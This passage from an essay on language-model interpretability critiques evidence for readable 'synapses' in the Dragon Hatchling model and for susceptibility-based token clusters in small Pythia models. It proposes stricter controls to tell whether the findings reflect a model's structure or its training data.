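σᵢⱼ ← uσᵢⱼ + yᵢxⱼ

where yᵢ is the activity of neuron i in one layer, xⱼ is the activity of neuron j in the next, and u makes old memories fade. The synapse strengthens only when both neurons are active. If each were active on 5% of tokens, independently of the other, both would be active on only 0.25%. A synapse can therefore be more selective than either of its neurons, which is a good reason to look for meaning there.

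Kosowski and colleagues looked for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences that mentioned a concept from sentences that didn't. They present two, one for currencies and one for countries. The currency synapse strengthened at "livre sterling" in French and at "British Pound" in English, so it doesn't seem to depend on one spelling.

To test it, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every sentence in one set with every sentence in the other. The currency sentence had the higher value in the equivalent of 2,368 of the 2,500 pairs, or 95%, and the reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁴. (The paper gives the rank-biserial correlation as 0.86, but 2 × 2,368/2,500 − 1 is 0.89.)

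Chance does not plausibly explain this result. The model had 49,152 neurons in four heads, so one head has about 151 million possible synapses, and a search that large will find many accidental matches. But the researchers say the new sentences confirmed a synapse they had already found. Even if we multiplied the p-value by 151 million, it would stay below 0.000002.

However, the p-value bears only on whether this synapse tends to be stronger after sentences about currencies than after sentences about politics. Pathway cites it as statistical verification that individual synapses each represent one coherent concept, "giving proof of interpretability", but that claim needs different evidence. The politics sentences probably mention countries, so they help rule out a general response to country names, but not a response to prices, budgets, banks or trade. A fair test of the label would include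 sentences about those subjects, and others that use "pound" as a unit of weight.

A tiny p-value also doesn't make the synapse a reliable detector. If the values in both sets followed bell curves of equal width, a result of 95% would mean that a cut-off could catch about 87% of currency sentences while wrongly flagging about 13% of the others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences mention a currency. The cut-off would flag about 17 of them and about 127 of the others, so only about one in eight flagged sentences would mention a currency. This matters because Pathway suggests that users could monitor synapses in real time to see which concepts are active during a decision.

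The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the synapse. To find out, we would have to reset the synapse while the model translates a sentence about money, and check whether this harms the translation of currency names more than the rest of the sentence.

We can't estimate what share of synapses are readable from one that was chosen because it was readable. To estimate that share, we could draw 200 active synapses at random, label each from one set of texts, and test the label on another. If 100 labels passed, the true share would probably be between 43% and 57%. If none passed, it would probably be below 2%. Kosowski and colleagues report no such sample.

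### Independent checks and missing comparisons

There seems to be no published independent test of the modules or the synapses. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a BDH model with 25.3 million parameters trained on 100 million bytes of Polish text. The aim was only to check that the architecture could learn and generate Polish, so the work doesn't bear on whether people can read the result. In a comment on the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, the research team appears to have promised code for the synapse experiments, which would make it much easier for others to repeat the search with new concepts and harder sentences.

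Since the researchers have already compared the graph with random low-rank products, the next comparisons should be stricter. The following are proposals:

| Proposed comparison | What it keeps | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire the graph | Each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing links | The modules are not a by-product of a few highly connected neurons |
| Replace the neurons' weights with draws from one bell-shaped cloud | The low rank and the correlations between the trained weights | The neurons form separate groups, not a continuum |
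| Train a model on scrambled text | The architecture, the training procedure and the frequency of each character | The modules depend on the order found in language |
| Repeat the synapse search in an untrained model | The architecture and the number of synapses to search | Training made the currency synapse selective |

The second comparison may be the most important. Neurons i and j have a strong link when j's column of E points in nearly the same direction as i's row of Dₓ. If training spread these directions smoothly over a few dimensions, the graph could have high modularity without natural boundaries, like Europe's road network. Random products use all 256 dimensions about equally, so comparing the graph with them can't detect this.

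We should also check whether the graph describes the model's computation. The 46,820 links leave out more than 99.9% of the block's entries, including all the negative ones, through which neurons inhibit each other. Researchers could run the model with only the retained links in that block and measure how much worse its predictions get. If the predictions hardly change, they could then remove one module at a time to see which predictions depend on it. If the predictions change a lot, much of the computation runs through connections that the graph leaves out.

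## Do clusters of model responses show the model's structure or its data's?

Most of the groupings so far have divided a model's own parts, but we can also group pieces of text by how those parts respond to them. Researchers at Timaeus have found hundreds of such clusters in small language models, and most have an obvious theme, such as months of the year or closing quotation marks. But these are also regularities of written text, and any competent model has to respond to them somehow. We could therefore learn a lot about the training data from a cluster and very little about how this particular model works.

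### How to measure a response

The method borrows the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material reacts to an outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small increase in how often the data contain a particular token y after a context x. We want to know how much this affects one component C of the model, usually an attention head. We can estimate this without retraining the model:

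1. We sample many weight settings w near the trained weights w*, each with a probability proportional to exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²]. L(w) is the average loss on the data. The constant nβ sets how strongly we favour settings with a low loss, and γ sets how close we stay to w*. In practice, gradient descent with added noise produces these samples.
2. We record φ_C(w), which is how much the average loss rises when only the weights of C differ from their trained values.
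3. We record ℓ_xy(w) − L(w), which is the loss on y after x minus the average loss.

The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities:

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Suppose three sampled changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one token by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The token's loss rises by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 more than the average. The covariance between these differences and the rises in average loss is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. A negative value means the token depends on this head more than most tokens do.

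*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) interprets a negative susceptibility as the head supporting the token and a positive one as the head suppressing it. But susceptibilities average zero over the data, so a positive value may only mean that the head helps this token less than it helps the average token.

Repeating the calculation for every component gives a vector for each token in its context. Two tokens have nearby vectors if they depend on the model's components in similar proportions.

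### A small model during training

Wang and colleagues applied this to a language model with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each vector therefore has 16 numbers, one per head. They calculated vectors for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, such as code, emails and court opinions, at four points in training, and plotted each set with UMAP. Early in training, the plot is a thin strip with all kinds of token mixed together. By the end, the strip is thicker, and word endings, numbers and brackets lie in separate bands. The researchers chose these categories beforehand and used them only to colour the points, so the bands come from the vectors.

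Earlier work had used other methods to identify the heads in this model's induction circuit, which continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. The strip thickens while this circuit forms. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of variance in induction tokens that lies along the second main direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. In each layer, the circuit's heads also stand out from the rest along this direction. This agreement with the earlier work is good evidence that susceptibilities can reveal something about the model.

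The pictures also revealed a new structure, a flap on the side of the strip that Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". It consists of some of the tokens that represent spaces, mostly those that follow other spaces. The number of preceding spaces tends to grow towards the edge of the fin, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces.

Because UMAP can create false clusters, the researchers varied the number of neighbours it considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that didn't appear every time. The fin isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, and they attribute this to the relevant information being in later components. The average susceptibilities, which don't depend on UMAP, also change with the number of preceding spaces.

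Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed structure for counting spaces, though they can't explain how it works. A simpler explanation is that the fin might reflect predictability instead of a count, since the next space becomes easier to predict as a run of spaces gets longer. We could test this by checking whether equally predictable tokens of other kinds, such as dashes in a long line of dashes, lie in the same region. The researchers also warn that the fin's prominence probably depends on their tokenizer, which often makes each space a separate token.

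All four models that Wang and colleagues trained from different seeds developed a fin and similar bands, although in two of them the fin never broke away from the main body during training. The models shared a design and a source of text, so we can't tell from this agreement which of the two is responsible. Different heads performed induction in different models, but the overall arrangement stayed much the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that this arrangement is to some degree a consequence of the architecture and the data. If so, the bands mostly show what these models have in common, and we have to look at the values for individual heads to see how the models differ.

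### Finding 510 clusters

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for clusters in a somewhat larger model, Pythia-14M, without relying on pictures. They say none of their claims rests on UMAP alone. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and 32 components, then rescaled the values so every component had the same spread. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger edges between closer tokens.

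They scored a set of tokens S by its conductance:

conductance(S) = w(S, rest) / min[vol(S), vol(rest)]

Here w(S, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave S, and vol is a set's volume, as in the n-cut. For a small set, conductance is the share of its edge strength that leads outside, so a low value means the set is well separated.

There are too many possible sets to check them all, so the algorithm starts from a random token and simulates a walk that follows the edges and occasionally jumps back to the start. It ranks the tokens by how often the walk visits them, adjusted for their number of edges, and selects the top portion of the ranking that has the lowest conductance. If this portion includes more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the algorithm treats them as part of a dense main body and discards them. If it has fewer than 20 tokens, the algorithm discards only the starting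 token. Otherwise it saves the portion as a cluster and removes those tokens. The algorithm repeats these steps from another token until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

The clustering produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, so they cover at most about 64% of the data. A language model wrote the labels and the researchers reviewed them. To check how consistent the clusters are, the researchers looked at 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters. In 11 clusters, at least 75% of the examples clearly fit one theme, and in seven of those 11, more than 90% did. This suggests the themes are real, although the researchers chose only some of the 12 clusters at random and didn't test whether the labels would also fit text from outside the cluster.

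The clusters reflect more than the tokens' spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, while one cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues take such cases as evidence that susceptibilities reflect how the model computes its predictions.

This is their best argument that the clusters show more than the identity of the token. But it doesn't separate the model's structure from the text's, because the two uses of the asterisk also have very different contexts. A program that counted the few tokens before each asterisk could probably tell "3 * 4" from "*et al*" without a language model. The difference between the vectors does suggest that the model's components matter in different proportions for the two uses. But one general mechanism that reads the preceding tokens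 could produce this difference, so it doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for each use.

### Why similar text gives similar responses

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory about the text. The theory uses a table with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token, where each entry is the probability q(y|x) that token y follows context x. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, rewrites this table as a sum of simpler parts called modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across next tokens.

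Their example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. The first is always followed by a capitalised word and the second by a newline. The third can be followed by either, and we can suppose that the chances are equal:

| Next token | First context | Second context | Third context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

One mode describes what the contexts have in common, which is that both continuations can follow a full stop. The other contrasts capitals with newlines. The third context scores zero on the second mode because it favours neither continuation.

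For real text, the theory gives

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

where χ_xy is the token's susceptibility vector and the sum runs over pairs of a context pattern α and a token pattern β. The number s_αβ(xy) is the context's score on α multiplied by the token's score on β. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and χ̄ makes the average over all tokens zero.

The scores depend only on the text. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar scores and should have similar vectors, almost regardless of the model. The model affects which differences are visible, since a difference in scores changes the vector only if the model responds to it. On this theory, a cluster is a regularity in the text that the model has learned. This is a weaker claim about the model than saying that some part of it specialises in the regularity.

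The theory is hard to test on real text because nobody knows the full table of probabilities. It also needs more than one response per mode to explain separate clusters. Gordon and colleagues emphasise the terms where α and β come from the same mode. In the example above, a capital after the first context has positive scores on both sides of the contrast, and a newline after the second has negative scores on both sides. The products are equal, so this term alone can't separate the two responses. Separating them requires the mixed terms, which combine the context pattern of one mode with the token pattern of the other.

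### Agreement with other methods and models

The researchers also compared their clusters with features from SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, because no SAEs were available for the smaller model. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active, relative to the surrounding text, on at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. To check that the matches were specific, the researchers measured the same features on tokens from other clusters chosen at random. Nearly all of the features were unusually active on less than 5% of those tokens.

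This agreement shows that the clusters are not unique to susceptibilities. But both methods could be picking up the same regularities in the text, as SAEs do even on models with random weights. The matches are also less specific than the baseline suggests. In the full list, four clusters of the word "and" match the same feature. Another feature matches five clusters with little in common, including "Let" at the start of maths problems, a LaTeX command and part of the email addresses at Enron, an energy company. It would be useful to measure the match rate for random groups of tokens with the same spelling. If half of those groups also had a match, the clusters' 50.8% match rate would mean very little.

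Gordon and colleagues then calculated susceptibilities for the same text in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters from Pythia-14M still had conductances well below 1 in these models, so their members tended to remain neighbours. The researchers say this makes the clusters less likely to be artefacts of one small model, which seems right. But the models share a tokenizer and training data, so we would expect the same result if the clusters mainly reflected the text. When discussing this result, the researchers describe the clusters as structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to.

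When the researchers clustered each larger model afresh, they found fewer clusters:

| Model | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 |

This doesn't mean that larger models have learned fewer regularities. Gordon and colleagues suggest that distances are noisier when there are more components, that larger models respond to more modes at once, and that their weights are harder to sample.

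The last of these problems may be serious. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied a related measure that uses the same kind of sampling. In Pythia-1B, standard sampler settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions produced samples that hardly depended on the loss. Ji and colleagues didn't test susceptibility clusters, and Gordon and colleagues used a modified sampler, so the problem may not carry over. But if it does, susceptibilities in the larger models describe weights that behave quite differently from the trained ones.

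### What the controls rule out

As a control for conductance, Gordon and colleagues used random sets of tokens, which had conductances of about 1. If we pick 1,000 of the 780,000 tokens at random, only about 0.1% of their edge strength will stay inside the set, so its conductance will be about 0.999. Random sets are a very weak control, because almost any set of tokens that are close together will have a lower conductance, whether or not there is a gap around it.

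Suppose the tokens lay evenly around a ring, each linked to the 22 nearest on either side. This ring has no clusters, but a run of 1,000 neighbouring tokens would have 506 edges leaving it and a volume of 44,000, for a conductance of about 0.01. The contrast would be smaller in the real data, which has many more dimensions, but the control has the same weakness. A better control would be to run the same search on a single bell-shaped cloud with the same correlations between components, and compare the number of clusters and their conductances. To check persistence in larger models, we could compare each cluster with random groups that contain the same tokens in other contexts.

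In a more informative control, reported in the appendices, Gordon and colleagues replaced the sampled weights with the trained weights plus plain random noise, added without regard to the loss. The same search then found 288 clusters instead of 510, with an average of 567 tokens instead of 976. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The text was the same in both cases, so the results depend on how the researchers probe the model.

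This result supports the choice of sampling method, but it doesn't show where the clusters come from. Plain noise gave values that were much more similar across components, so it may just be worse at detecting the same regularities in text. The control also used the same trained model, so it can't show which clusters required training.

### Comparisons that would separate model from text

The appendices don't include an untrained model. The theory predicts that responses are close to zero before a model has learned a pattern, but the researchers rescale each component before clustering, which could make weak responses look as strong as any others. Running the same analysis on a model with random weights would show which clusters come from the text and the architecture alone. Sampling around random weights is difficult because the samples drift away from them toward lower loss, so it would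 help to analyze checkpoints from early in training too. The changes Wang and colleagues saw during training suggest that many clusters would be missing at first. Their absence would show that the model had to learn the regularities, but not that it has a separate part for each.

Gordon and colleagues also don't report clusters built from text statistics alone. We could describe each token by the few tokens before it and how often it follows them in a large text corpus, then run the same clustering algorithm. If this recovered most of the 510 clusters, the clusters would be a poor guide to what is distinctive about Pythia-14M. Any it missed would be the best candidates for further study, although a richer description of the text might recover those too.

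They also do not test the clusters by intervening on the model's components. Suppose two heads have strongly negative susceptibilities for asterisks used as multiplication signs but not for asterisks that mark italics. Removing these heads should raise the loss on multiplication signs much more than on italics markers, and more than removing other heads of similar overall importance does. The test would be partly circular, since susceptibilities already measure how the loss changes when weights change. But those weight changes are small and random, so removing a head would still show whether the prediction holds for a large, specific change.

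In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data. In a small language model, giving more weight to tokens associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters. These experiments show that susceptibilities can predict how training will change a model. But because the fin follows the data so closely, they don't settle whether it represents a separate mechanism.

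Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the model's structure from the data's. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets from training data that two rules both classified perfectly. One rule checked that the brackets were properly nested, and the other checked only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the two solutions, and found the largest differences on strings that were almost nested or almost equal in number. When they changed the training data accordingly, the proportion of models that learned each rule shifted.

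Both solutions fit the same training data perfectly, so differences between their susceptibilities can't come from the data alone. We could test clusters the same way. We would train two language models on the same text until they predict it equally well, then use interventions to confirm that they handle some pattern differently. If their clusters for that pattern differed more than those of two models that handle it the same way, we could learn something about the models from the clusters that we couldn't learn from the text.
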